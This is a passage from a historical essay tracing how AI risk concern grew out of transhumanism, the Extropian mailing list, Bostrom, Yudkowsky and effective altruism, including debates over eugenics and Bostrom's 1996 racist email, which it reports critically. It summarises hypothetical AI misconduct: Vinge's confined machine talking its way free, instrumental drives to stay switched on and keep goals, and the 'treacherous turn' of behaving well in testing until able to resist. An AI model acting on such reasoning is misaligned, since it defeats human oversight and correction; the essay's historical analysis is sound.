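Max More's 1990 essay "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy" is widely considered a founding text of modern transhumanism. More says that he and his colleagues coined the word independently and that Huxley's use of it came to light only years later. But in early issues of *Extropy*, More's magazine, Dunér found a 1991 list of new words that credits Huxley with "transhuman" and More with "transhumanism", although Huxley had coined the second word and not the first. Another list, published two years later, leaves Huxley out. Dunér does not accuse More of concealing a debt, and thinks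 he may well have come up with "transhumanism" independently.

"Transhuman" had been in circulation for some time. In *Cyborg* (1965), the American author D. S. Halacy borrowed it from Huxley to describe a superior being who knows his potential and can work towards it. Fereidoun Esfandiary, a futurist who taught in New York and renamed himself FM-2030, put Halacy's book on his reading lists. FM-2030 published *Are You a Transhuman?* in 1989, and More gave it a favourable review in *Extropy*. More's list of recommended books included one on longevity by the science journalist Albert Rosenfeld, who attributes the word "trans-humans" to Huxley, and one by the physicist Freeman Dyson, who acknowledged debts to Haldane and Bernal.

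So there is a documented path, but most of it is second-hand. A reader could pick up a word from these books, and Huxley's picture of a species about to take charge of its own evolution, without learning that he had wanted some people sterilised. The picture matters more than the word, since Dunér finds it throughout the later movement, together with Huxley's belief that evolution is accelerating and that the human species is unfinished.

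Much of transhumanism came from other sources. Robert Ettinger, the physics teacher who launched cryonics in the 1960s, grew up reading the science fiction magazine *Amazing Stories*, and after being wounded in the Second World War he became convinced that people should try to live forever. His *Man into Superman* (1972), which was also on More's list, uses the word "transhumanity", but Ettinger later said he could not remember where he had met "transhuman". He had read much of the older generation and thought little of it. He saw Shaw and Wells as old-fashioned socialists who only wanted better institutions. He thought the eugenicists had not understood how fast change would come, since genetic engineering would improve people already alive. That complaint gives Gebru and Torres some support. Ettinger rejected the eugenicists' method as too slow but kept something of their aim, which is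 almost exactly what Gebru and Torres mean by a second wave.

The new transhumanists, however, differed from Huxley on several points. Huxley focused on the species and had spent the 1930s recommending that experts plan society, whereas Max More focused on the individual and rejected all central control. He also objected that no philosophy could satisfy people if it left each of them to die. Some of the new transhumanists expected posthumans who would not be organisms at all. Dunér connects this expectation with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and with the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who argued in 1962 that the human species had invented its own successor. She treats it as a break with Huxley, who never imagined a future without biology. The hope for intelligent machines that *Extropy* offered its readers did not come from Huxley.

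A French article on Huxley and Esfandiary, *Aux origines contemporaines du transhumanisme* (2015), draws a similar contrast. Huxley felt responsible for future evolution, whereas Esfandiary wanted the freedom to try out every possibility as a kind of play, and the article concludes that the two attitudes do not really combine. Dunér sees more continuity, though she too thinks the focus had shifted from the species to the individual by the 1980s.

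Transhumanists have given their movement a more flattering ancestry. Ettinger traced his from Gilgamesh to himself. Bostrom's history opens with prehistoric burials and a wish for new capacities "as ancient as our species itself", and the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology notes that transhumanists often claim the Enlightenment as their true heritage. Dunér rejects this ancestry, arguing that nobody before Darwin could have thought of humanity as an unfinished biological species. She also thinks the movement would probably have arisen even if Huxley had never coined the word "transhumanism".

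She concludes that transhumanism and eugenics share an impulse to relieve suffering and perfect human beings, which she calls the "eugenic impulse", a term from the historian Nathaniel Comfort. She accepts that transhumanism has ties to eugenic thought, but argues that the same impulse also motivates prenatal testing and genetic counselling. On her account, this ancestry is therefore not unique to transhumanists, and anyone who has used such services shares it to some degree.

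### Race and fertility

The Extropians' mailing list provides more damaging evidence than any of this. In a 1996 thread about offensive ways of speaking, Bostrom, then a student in his early twenties, wrote that blunt and repugnant formulations appealed to him if they were correct. His example was the statement that Black people are more stupid than white people. He wrote that he liked the sentence and thought it was true, by which he meant a difference in average IQ. He then used a racial slur to illustrate what most people would take him to be saying.

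Bostrom published the message himself in January 2023, with an apology, after hearing that someone was searching the archive for embarrassing material. He called it disgusting, denied that it represented his views then or now, and said that he had apologised on the list within a day of writing it. He also denied supporting eugenics in the usual sense. He took no position on whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, saying that this was not his field and that he would leave the debate to people who knew more.

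Torres's complaint that the apology left out the claim itself is based largely on that last answer. The complaint is reasonable, because someone who had come to think the claim false could easily have said so.

The thread shows what Bostrom, a future leader of work on existential risk, was willing to write and what he expected the list to tolerate. It is weaker evidence of descent from Huxley. Claims about race and IQ were widespread in 1996, two years after Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray published *The Bell Curve*. Bostrom wrote that he was relying on what he had read, and an Extropian could find such opinions without Huxley, who had campaigned against racial science. They may well go back to the eugenicists, but through American psychology rather than transhumanism.

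The passage on fertility in Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, headed "'Dysgenic' pressures", is closer to the older tradition. "Dysgenic" is the eugenicists' own term for whatever makes a population's heredity worse. The fear that the less gifted will outbreed the gifted appears in Haldane's *Daedalus*, although *The Bell Curve* had also revived it. Bostrom did not press the point. He noted that IQ scores had risen through the twentieth century and that human evolution is so slow that other developments would overtake it. He added that parents would soon be able to give their children genes associated with intelligence, which in Gebru and Torres's terms is a second-wave remedy for a first-wave worry.

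### Compulsion and choice

Transhumanists usually reply to the charge of eugenics that the old programmes were compulsory. They want adults to be free to alter their own bodies, and many would also let parents choose for their children. The philosopher Nicholas Agar defended choice by parents as "liberal eugenics" in 1998 and later in a book of that name. In his view, a state that promoted no single ideal of a good human being would avoid the central wrong of the earlier programmes. Gebru and Torres are unconvinced and think the old prejudices survived.

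Historians have questioned this reply's account of the past. Dunér, who draws on the work of Diane Paul and Alison Bashford, points out that eugenics never relied only on state compulsion. In 1926 Huxley dismissed talk of "eugenic policemen" as a travesty, and Muller wanted volunteers. The British eugenicist Herbert Brewer suggested in 1935 that parents would feel a deeper bond with a child they had conceived from a chosen donor. Dunér compares this with Bostrom's speculation in 2003 that some parents might find it easier to love a child whom enhancement had made bright, beautiful and healthy. If parental choice makes eugenics liberal, then some of the old eugenics was liberal too.

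Other critics object to the choice itself. Jürgen Habermas argues in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) that a person whose parents designed her genes to suit their own plans may be unable to see herself as the author of her life, because she cannot contest her genome as she can her upbringing. Michael Sandel objects in *The Case against Perfection* (2007) to the parents' desire for mastery, which he thinks destroys their capacity to accept a child as a gift. Robert Sparrow, in a 2011 article on John Harris and Julian Savulescu, worries about the combined effect of private choices. If parents ought to have the child with the best prospects, then in a prejudiced society they will have reason to select the traits that people are rewarded for having, and the result may look much like the old eugenics even though no one ordered it.

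These are serious objections to choosing the genes of one's children, but they have little bearing on an adult who takes a drug to live longer or arranges to have her own body frozen. Much of the transhumanism of the 1990s was of this second kind. Galton's subject was heredity, and stretching "eugenics" to cover a wish for personal immortality makes it harder to say what was so wrong with the sterilisation laws.

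### What the argument about AI needs

Some eugenic ideas passed into transhumanism, and some people who later worked on AI risk held opinions that a first-wave eugenicist would have recognised. This matters to AI risk concern only if at least one of its four premises relies on the eugenic ideas.

All four are claims about engineering or power: what people can build, how the machines get their goals, what pursuing a goal requires, and whether anyone could put things right afterwards. Someone could accept them all while believing that every human population has the same genetic endowment, or while having no opinion about heredity.

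If concern about AI risk contains a eugenic assumption, it is most plausibly in the idea of intelligence. Galton wanted to rank people by natural ability, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor lies behind performance on different mental tests. Talk of machines "more intelligent than us" can seem to assume a single scale for all minds, with the eugenicists' rankings of human beings somewhere in the middle. Some writing on AI does borrow from that tradition. The first version of "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023), a paper on GPT-4 by Microsoft researchers, took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper statement in which psychologists defended much of the science in *The Bell Curve*.

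The first premise concerns performance at most intellectual tasks, and it does not depend on the ladder. One can compare performance task by task without supposing that a single quantity explains it, let alone that people inherit that quantity. For example, anyone could tell that IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 without a theory of human ability. If intelligence is a collection of separate skills, a machine might overtake people at some of them long before others. That could affect the probability of the first premise, but it would not make the premise eugenic.

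Transhumanist ideas have more influence on what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom could list a decline in average intelligence among existential risks only because he counted lost potential as well as extinction. If someone fears AI chiefly because it might prevent a glorious posthuman future, that fear depends on valuing such a future, which Huxley helped make conceivable. A reader who finds that future worthless or sinister can reject this reason for concern, but the deaths of the people now alive would still be a catastrophe, whatever one believes about heredity.

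## From the Extropians to the first organised work on AI risk

Max More may have arrived at transhumanism without reading Huxley. The link between the Extropians and the first organised work on AI risk is less uncertain, because Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky both wrote to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s. Over the next two decades they produced many of the texts and institutions that turned a worry about AI into a field. They cited each other and shared friends and funders. If concern about AI risk inherited its content from an earlier movement in the genealogy, the evidence should be here.

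### Vinge and the mailing list

In *The Extropian Creed*, a critical portrait of the movement, Ben Goertzel described the Extropians' e-mail list as hugely active and said their magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the Web in 1997. He listed Ray Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Eric Drexler among the well-known people behind the movement. Drexler had popularised nanotechnology, the idea of machines that build things atom by atom. The movement's general mood was cheerful. *The Tomorrow People*, Jim McClellan's 1995 cover story in the London *Observer*, ran under a line saying that Extropians thought it was "time to stop fretting about the future".

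The Singularity was one of the list's standard topics. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* (Krieger, Forste and colleagues) covered it alongside uploading, cryonics and nanotechnology, and included a question about when it would occur, not whether. The idea came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and that events would then be beyond any hope of human control. He wrote the paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, not for the Extropians. He credited the core of the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who had described an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s.

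Good had thought that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge doubted that it would be docile. Drexler had proposed keeping superhuman machines safe by confining them physically or building rules into them, and Vinge argued against both methods. On confinement, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. On rules, he argued that any strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour people who built machines without them. He expected legal bans to fail for the same reason.

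Vinge named human extinction as one possible result, though not the most frightening. He also imagined a world in which minds roughly equal to ours are bred for a single dull task and survive as components of larger minds. So by 1993 an Extropian could read that people would soon build machines far more capable than themselves, that nobody could reliably confine such machines, and that the result might be human extinction. Vinge said much less about why the machines would do harm. He reasoned from the gap in power and from the way people treat animals, and said almost nothing about machines developing goals their makers had not intended.

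### Yudkowsky's case for speed

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he announced two essays to the Extropian list. One was a practical guide to enhancing human intelligence. The other was "Staring Into The Singularity", and his message *Sites* (1996) summed up its moral as an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Ten days later, he explained in *Nanotechnology* (1996) that he was writing to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*, because other members had debated whether to contact this person and none had done so.

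Yudkowsky valued the Extropians mainly as a means to the Singularity. In a reply to a thread called *Skeptics Take on the Extropian Concept*, Yudkowsky (1998) described them as a distinct culture with its own rules, art and terminology. He thought this culture was helping to bring about the Singularity by improving the public image of AI and encouraging researchers who belonged to it. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) openly credited the idea to Vinge, offering guesses about life after "Vernor Vinge's Singularity", but Yudkowsky had not adopted Vinge's warning about it.

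Yudkowsky had an argument for ignoring the warning, which he set out and disowned eleven years later in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). He had reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is equally good, so that possibility can be ignored when deciding what to do. We can therefore act as if life has a meaning. People have argued for thousands of years without finding out what it is, so the best course is to build a mind clever enough to find out. Someone may object that this mind would wipe out humanity. But either that would be the right thing to do, which there is no reason to believe, or nothing is right and the objector has no grounds for complaint.

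The argument depends on the assumption that a mind clever enough to discover what is right will do it. Someone had already pointed out to the young Yudkowsky that intelligence and goodness are different things, but he thought this was obviously mistaken. Many philosophers since Plato, not only transhumanists, have held something like his belief. Anyone who holds it has little reason to worry about AI risk, since they would expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to do the right thing.

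### Yudkowsky's change of mind

By his own account, Yudkowsky changed his mind in stages over about five years. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008) he traces his first doubt to 1997 or 1998, when he was arguing with "fellow technophiles" about whether people could defend themselves against nanotechnology. He does not name the forum, though the Extropian list is an obvious candidate. Some of the others thought defence would be easy, perhaps behind walls of artificial diamond. Yudkowsky answered that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon, and that programmers could not secure even computer networks, where they control every bit. By the end of the debate he had noticed for the first time that intelligent life on Earth might not survive. But he concluded only that AI had to come before nanotechnology, which gave him a new reason to hurry with his existing plan.

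The Singularity Institute began in 2000 to build AI, with money from Brian Atkins, a supporter of Yudkowsky's project. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of an encyclopedia-style entry, describes its goal as a theory of Friendly AI and software that implemented it. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls noticing in 2000 that his argument had a gap, because some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. He justified spending time on this by thinking that Atkins would probably have that preference, and that it seemed wrong to take his money for a project that ignored it. Yudkowsky considered the problem small and thought he could fix it by giving the AI a fallback morality to use if it discovered no meaning. But to write that fallback, he had to ask for the first time how anyone could put a morality into a machine.

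Yudkowsky gave his first long answer in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (June 2001). The paper used "Friendly AI" to mean systems that benefit people and do not harm them once they can make real plans to reach goals. He assumed that such systems might very quickly improve far beyond the human level and that nobody could constrain them by force. He called assumptions like these "conservative" in the sense that a bridge designer is conservative when she allows for more traffic than she expects. He described the stakes as "simply, the future of humanity". The opening pages carry praise from Goertzel and Drexler.

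Yet he was optimistic. He argued that AIs would not resent their makers or rebel against them, because selfishness is a trait that evolution gave to humans. He also considered a sceptic's story in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and it converts the solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. Yudkowsky pointed out that everyone who hears the story knows at once that this is unfriendly behaviour. He thought that if someone could build an AI with the same understanding, its designers might not have to give anything up to make it safe. In his table of contents he put minus signs beside regulation and "relinquishment", meaning a decision not to build the technology.

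The real break came late in 2002, when Yudkowsky saw what his 1997 proposals would have done if anyone had carried them out. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) he compares himself to someone who had planned to build a gun, load it and put it to his own head. He had always known that he could die, but he had treated the long-term future as indestructible. He now thought that only a very small fraction of possible AI designs would turn out well. He concluded that not knowing a plan would fail was no reason to expect it to work, and that nobody should proceed without positive knowledge that it was safe.

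He wrote this account six to eleven years after the events, in a series of essays meant to teach better reasoning, and it is structured like a conversion story. He warns that his memory is fallible and says he finds his old writings too painful to reread. The 1996 message and the 2001 publication confirm that he moved from urging speed to worrying about survival, but the only evidence for the date of the final break is his own account.

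After the break, he still intended to build AI once he understood how. A reader commenting on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quoted a message that Yudkowsky wrote on 9 December 2002, around the time of the break. In it he said he would like research organisations to work on enhancing human intelligence, but nobody was going to pay for this while computers kept getting faster. He concluded that AI was the option left. He later changed his view again, and came to hold that nobody should build such a system under anything like present conditions.

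### Bostrom's papers

Bostrom began with forecasting. In "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998) he compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the trend in computer hardware, and argued that machines would surpass people within the first third of the twenty-first century. He thought people would probably build such machines even without a guarantee that they would never do harm, but he did not pursue the point.

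He did so in "Existential Risks" (2002), which appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. The World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had co-founded, started the journal in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, so the paper that launched the study of existential risk came out in the movement's own periodical. Bostrom listed the ways in which humanity might suddenly end, roughly from most to least probable. The first four were the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, and a badly programmed superintelligence. The makers of a superintelligence might mistakenly give it goals that led it to annihilate humankind. Bostrom's example was a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, and kills the person who asked.

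This is almost exactly the story in *Creating Friendly AI*, and Bostrom referred readers to an earlier draft of that work for further analysis. That reference and the peculiarity of the example are good evidence that he got it from Yudkowsky. The story may be older than both texts, since Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit a version of it to Minsky in their standard AI textbook. Yudkowsky had told it to say that a good design might get round the problem, whereas Bostrom listed it among the ways the world could end.

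His acknowledgements show how the circles overlapped. He thanked Atkins, who funded the Singularity Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson, who posted regularly on the Extropian list. He also thanked John Leslie, a Canadian philosopher whose *The End of the World* (1996) had already surveyed threats to human survival and who had no part in the Extropian movement.

Bostrom introduced the now famous paperclip example in "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003), a paper for a volume on decision-making in humans and machines. A superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It would have no reason to want a different goal, so the outcome depends on the goal its makers give it at the start. By 2003 the argument contained all four premises of AI risk concern.

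But Bostrom concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible. If it came before advanced nanotechnology, he reasoned, it could protect people from nanotechnology and much else, whereas if nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both. Yudkowsky remembered adopting the same reasoning after the nanotechnology debate of 1997 or 1998. Bostrom could have taken it from him, or both could have picked it up from conversations in Drexler's circle, where people had worried for years about self-replicating machines. Either way, in this circle the fear of extinction through technology was at first mainly a fear of nanotechnology, and many regarded AI as the remedy.

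### Oxford, LessWrong and *Superintelligence*

In 2005 Bostrom became the first director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which was funded by a school that James Martin, a British writer on computing, had endowed there. Bostrom's colleagues included Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher and fellow contributor to the Extropian list. Hanson, who taught at George Mason University in Virginia, became a research associate, and Drexler joined later. The institute worked on human enhancement as well as catastrophic risk, so Gebru and Torres have good grounds for treating it as a transhumanist institution.

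From 2006 the institute sponsored *Overcoming Bias*, a blog written mainly by Hanson and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky published most of the Sequences there, including his accounts of his change of mind, before he founded LessWrong in 2009. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković for Oxford University Press, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could kill people without hating them, because they are made of atoms that it could use for something else. That year the institute informally surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Their median estimate of the chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent.

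In a long debate on the blog in 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether one machine could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool whose tools were so good at improving its other tools that it could suddenly enter and dominate most industries, and asked what would convince an investor that such a company had even a tiny chance. He thought improvements normally spread through an economy, so no single project was likely to run far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky thought a machine redesigning its own intelligence would break this pattern. Because both men had been Extropians, it is hard to attribute Yudkowsky's position to Extropianism.

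Bostrom assembled the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, which contradicts the assumption behind Yudkowsky's 1997 argument. Drawing partly on work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, he also argues for instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate aims are useful for nearly every final goal. A machine that wants to make paperclips, cure cancer or prove theorems will do better if it stays switched on, keeps its present goals and acquires more resources. He adds that a machine too weak to resist its makers would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to resist them, so good behaviour in testing might mean little. He calls this the treacherous turn.

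Yudkowsky clearly influenced the book. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, wrote in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Yudkowsky had developed many of the initial arguments about AI risk. Garfinkel was urging his fellow effective altruists to defer to Yudkowsky less, and pointed out that Yudkowsky had made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career. These included that nanotechnology was likely to cause extinction soon and that his own small team might well build AGI before 2010.

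### Thiel, Tallinn and DeepMind

Globaia, in its summary of Gebru and Torres, names Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as major funders. This much is easy to confirm. The Singularity Institute's list of past donors credits Thiel's foundation with about $1.6 million, and Thiel helped to start the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that the institute ran from 2006 to 2012. Kurzweil also helped to start it, and the speakers included both people who longed for the Singularity and people who feared it. Thiel later lost patience with those who feared it, and in a 2023 speech at the Oxford Union he attacked both Bostrom and Yudkowsky for their pessimism about technology.

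Mara Hvistendahl reported in *The Guardian* in 2019 that Tallinn's interest in AI risk began in 2007, when he came across an essay predicting the end of the human era. The essay was Yudkowsky's "Staring Into The Singularity", written a decade earlier to make people hurry towards that event. Tallinn accepted its prediction but rejected its transhumanist moral, and his fear led him to fund research on how to survive the event. He arranged to meet Yudkowsky, became a donor to his institute and went on to help found others.

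The connection with DeepMind is harder to pin down. In an interview with R. U. Sirius, a former editor of the transhumanist magazine *h+*, Torres said that Demis Hassabis attended many transhumanist conferences and that Shane Legg spoke at the Singularity Summits (*TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius 2023). Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 Summit, the year they co-founded DeepMind, and Thiel was an early investor. The journalist Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, that Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel. Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously. Altman was teasing a critic, but he had no obvious reason to invent the story.

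None of this shows that transhumanism was why Hassabis wanted to build AGI. Attending a conference is weak evidence of belief, especially when investors attend it too. The evidence about Legg is better, and it covers his worry about AI as well as his ambition to build it. In 2008 he commented under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that Yudkowsky's plan to solve safety first was risky, because someone without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and because others would build a powerful system before Yudkowsky had finished. Yudkowsky replied that safety and building AGI were the same problem, since doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI". In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century and put the chance that badly made AI would lead to human extinction soon after reaching human level at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". So at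 least one founder of DeepMind had taken the argument about AI risk from this circle, or had discussed it there at length, and he built the company anyway.

### Inheritance or dissent

On one account, AI risk concern is part of transhumanism. The World Transhumanist Association's founding declaration, which Bostrom helped to write, said that it would be tragic if technophobia prevented the benefits of new technology, and also tragic if a disaster or war involving advanced technology drove intelligent life extinct. Bostrom's 2002 paper developed the second concern. Because the movement already recognised this kind of danger, he did not have to break with it to write about the danger of AI.

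In the other account, concern about AI arose as dissent from Extropian optimism. *The Extropian Principles* (More 1998) made optimism one of the movement's principles, and in 2004 More proposed a "proactionary principle" to counter what he saw as excessive caution about new technology. Yudkowsky says that his childhood faith in technology broke, and that he resisted the change for years because admitting any danger felt like joining the other side. The worry was still uncommon among transhumanists later. Sirius told Torres that when he edited *h+* in 2007–2010, people in the movement mostly talked about life extension and other enhancements, and that he had hardly come across the idea of sacrificing people now for the far future. Torres said this sounded right.

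Each account fits one of the two men, so the history does not force a choice between them. But the choice affects what the genealogy can show. If the concern was an ordinary part of transhumanism, then Gebru and Torres are right to place it inside the bundle, and someone who rejects the transhumanist vision has some reason to re-examine fears that grew out of it. A dissenter, however, keeps only some of the group's beliefs. Martin Luther was a Catholic monk, and nobody could explain his theology without the Church, yet his objection to indulgences hardly inherits the faults of the people who sold them. Yudkowsky likewise kept the Extropians' expectation of superhuman machines, but he came to fear such machines when he gave up the Extropians' confidence that they would be good.

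Despite the dissent, the genealogy still helps explain Yudkowsky. Torres suggests that fear of AI grew out of the hope for utopia. This can't be the whole explanation for the field, but it describes him rather well. When he noticed that everyone might die, he was shaken by the possible loss of a future he had cared about more than his own life. People don't need this background to be alarmed that a machine might kill them, but it may explain why he, rather than some calmer engineer, spent his life on the problem.

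### What passed along the link

The Extropians were clearly linked to the first organised work on AI risk. Yudkowsky named Vinge and wrote to the Extropian list, Bostrom cited Yudkowsky, and people from the list staffed the Oxford institute. It is harder to establish whether the argument could have come from elsewhere, and whether its content was passed on through these links.

The vocabulary of AI risk plainly came from the transhumanists. "Singularity" reached the public largely through them, "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term, and Bostrom coined "existential risk" in a transhumanist journal. This vocabulary has since faded without much effect on the argument. In 2013 the Singularity Institute dropped "Singularity" from its name and continued the same research.

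The institutions also descend from the Extropian circle, more completely than Gebru and Torres's argument requires. An Extropian founded the first organisation devoted to the problem, and former Extropians ran or staffed the Oxford institute. The documents support the claim that organised work on AI risk began among transhumanists. But some of the money, such as James Martin's, came from outside the circle, and many people who joined the field later never read *Extropy*.

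The premises have a more mixed history. Vinge took from Good the idea that people may build machines far more capable than themselves, and the Extropians took it from Vinge. Vinge also argued that nobody could confine such a machine, and he presented that argument to aerospace engineers before he shared it with anyone on the Extropians' mailing list. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, likewise traces the intelligence explosion to Good, with Vinge and Kurzweil as later writers. Vinge's long quotation from Good confirms this ancestry, which might otherwise be doubted because members of a movement have an interest in choosing a respectable ancestor.

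Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky and Bostrom developed the premise about goals, turning a general unease about powerful machines into the precise claim that a machine can be extremely intelligent and still have goals its makers never intended. Others had already worried that a machine might do what it was told and not what anyone wanted. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom put the worry at the centre of the argument, and later writers on AI risk took it from them more often than from anyone else. This is the strongest case of descent in the content of the argument. The claim passed from one member of the Extropian circle to another, but Yudkowsky reached it by rejecting what he had believed as an Extropian.

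In these texts, the danger from machines is a reason to pursue human enhancement, which Gebru and Torres call second-wave eugenics. Vinge hoped that "intelligence amplification", the ever closer linking of people and computers, would be an easier and perhaps safer route than pure AI. Yudkowsky announced a guide to raising human intelligence in the same message as his essay on the Singularity, and in December 2002 he still wished that someone would fund such work. Someone who objects to enhancement can therefore reject this remedy without affecting the argument that the machines are dangerous.

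## Effective altruism, longtermism and cosmism

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had put together the argument about AI risk by 2003, eight years before anyone founded an organisation with "effective altruism" in its name, so the argument cannot have come from effective altruism. But AI risk might have been part of the movement from the start, or members who already had other causes might have taken it up later.

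Torres has given two accounts of how effective altruism began. In a June 2023 article for Truthdig, they suggested that it came from Rationalists turning to ethics. The evidence is much better for the second account, which Esther Menhard reports in *An odd and peculiar ideology*, an interview for the German site netzpolitik.org. There Torres traces the movement to the philosopher Peter Singer and to an Oxford society for fighting global poverty.

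### Singer, GiveWell and the Oxford pledge

Singer wrote "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) while millions of refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. His argument rests on the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in and save the child, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer saw no moral difference between that child and one starving thousands of miles away, and concluded that people in rich countries should give away far more than they do.

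None of this is about technology or the future of the species. Singer does appear in Torres's account of eugenics, however. In the conversation published by Truthdig, Torres pointed to *Should the Baby Live?* (1985), in which Singer and Helga Kuhse defend ending the lives of some severely disabled newborns. Many disabled people find that view abhorrent, and some consider it eugenic. But it concerns suffering and the wishes of parents, not the heredity of a population, and the pond argument does not depend on it.

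Singer said little about which charities to choose. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who worked at a hedge fund, wanted to know what their own donations achieved and found that charities could rarely tell them. In 2007 they founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar and has mostly recommended work against malaria and other diseases of poverty. In Oxford, Toby Ord was living on about £9,000 a year as a graduate student and giving away some £2,000. In 2009 he and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income. In its first year 64 people joined and pledged $21 million, according to *History of effective altruism*.

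MacAskill and Benjamin Todd launched 80,000 Hours in February 2011. Later that year, 17 members voted on a name for a charity that would cover both projects and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". MacAskill recalls in *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’* that the choice took "a painfully long amount of time". The name was meant for the charity, but the movement also came to be called effective altruism.

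Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running the Singularity Institute, objected when the Centre later presented the movement as having grown mainly out of Giving What We Can. He had a point, since Yudkowsky was writing on LessWrong about how to give efficiently in 2009, and Rationalists were among the movement's early members. Ord was also familiar with transhumanism. In 2006 he and Bostrom published "The Reversal Test", which argues that much of the opposition to enhancing human intelligence comes from status quo bias. So at least one founder of effective altruism knew Bostrom's work well and could have made AI the cause from the start, but he started a society for giving money to the poor instead.

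### How AI risk entered effective altruism

Karnofsky's change of mind is the best-documented route. In 2012 he posted a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong, advising people not to give it money. He doubted that an AI would have to be an agent pursuing goals, since people might build something more like a tool that answers questions and leaves them to act. He also saw little sign that the institute's staff could handle the problem they had chosen. By 2016 he was running Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had grown out of GiveWell and was funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. That year the foundation made AI risk a priority, and Karnofsky publicly attributed his change of mind to years of talking with people who worried about AI, including AI researchers. In 2017 the foundation granted OpenAI $30 million.

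Other people came to the subject through philosophy. Torres told Menhard that in the early 2010s a group of effective altruists read Bostrom and concluded that most of the people they could help had not been born yet. Some came through the movement's conferences. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru recalled an acquaintance telling her about AI at one of them. The acquaintance said the keynote speaker, Peter Thiel, had told the audience that people who wanted to save the world had to work on artificial intelligence.

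In each case, effective altruists inherited an existing worry from people whom the genealogy correctly places among the transhumanists. They contributed a respectable Oxford address, and money and salaried jobs on a scale that the Singularity Institute never had. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay in *Radical Philosophy*, Crary (2023) also says that the movement began with poverty and the treatment of animals in factory farms, and that groups affiliated with it came to direct more than $400 million a year.

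Surveys of members show the same order of events. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, reported that 42 per cent of respondents in 2019 had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57 per cent had moved away from global poverty and 54 per cent, or roughly 23 per cent of all respondents, had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. The most involved members cared more about these causes and less about poverty than other members did, which gives some support to critics who say the leadership had moved further than the membership.

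Many effective altruists never shifted their focus to AI risk. Global poverty was the clear favourite cause in 2015 and still shared first place with AI risk in 2022. By 2024 animal welfare had also joined the leading causes. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Rethink Priorities' summary of the 2024 results, reports that at least half of respondents thought every cause on the list should get significant resources, including the lowest-rated, climate change and mental health. Respondents to such surveys are self-selected, and they can rate a cause highly without giving anything up. Still, the surveys would not show these results if belief in AI risk were a condition of membership.

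Brennan says it is not uncommon for an effective altruist to accept the argument about AI risk while rejecting transhumanism. Brennan is a sympathetic observer and gives no count, but the claim is plausible because someone who joined to buy malaria nets did not need a view about posthumans. Brennan adds that some effective altruists work on preventing engineered pandemics and still spend a fifth of their salary on nets.

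### The longtermist argument

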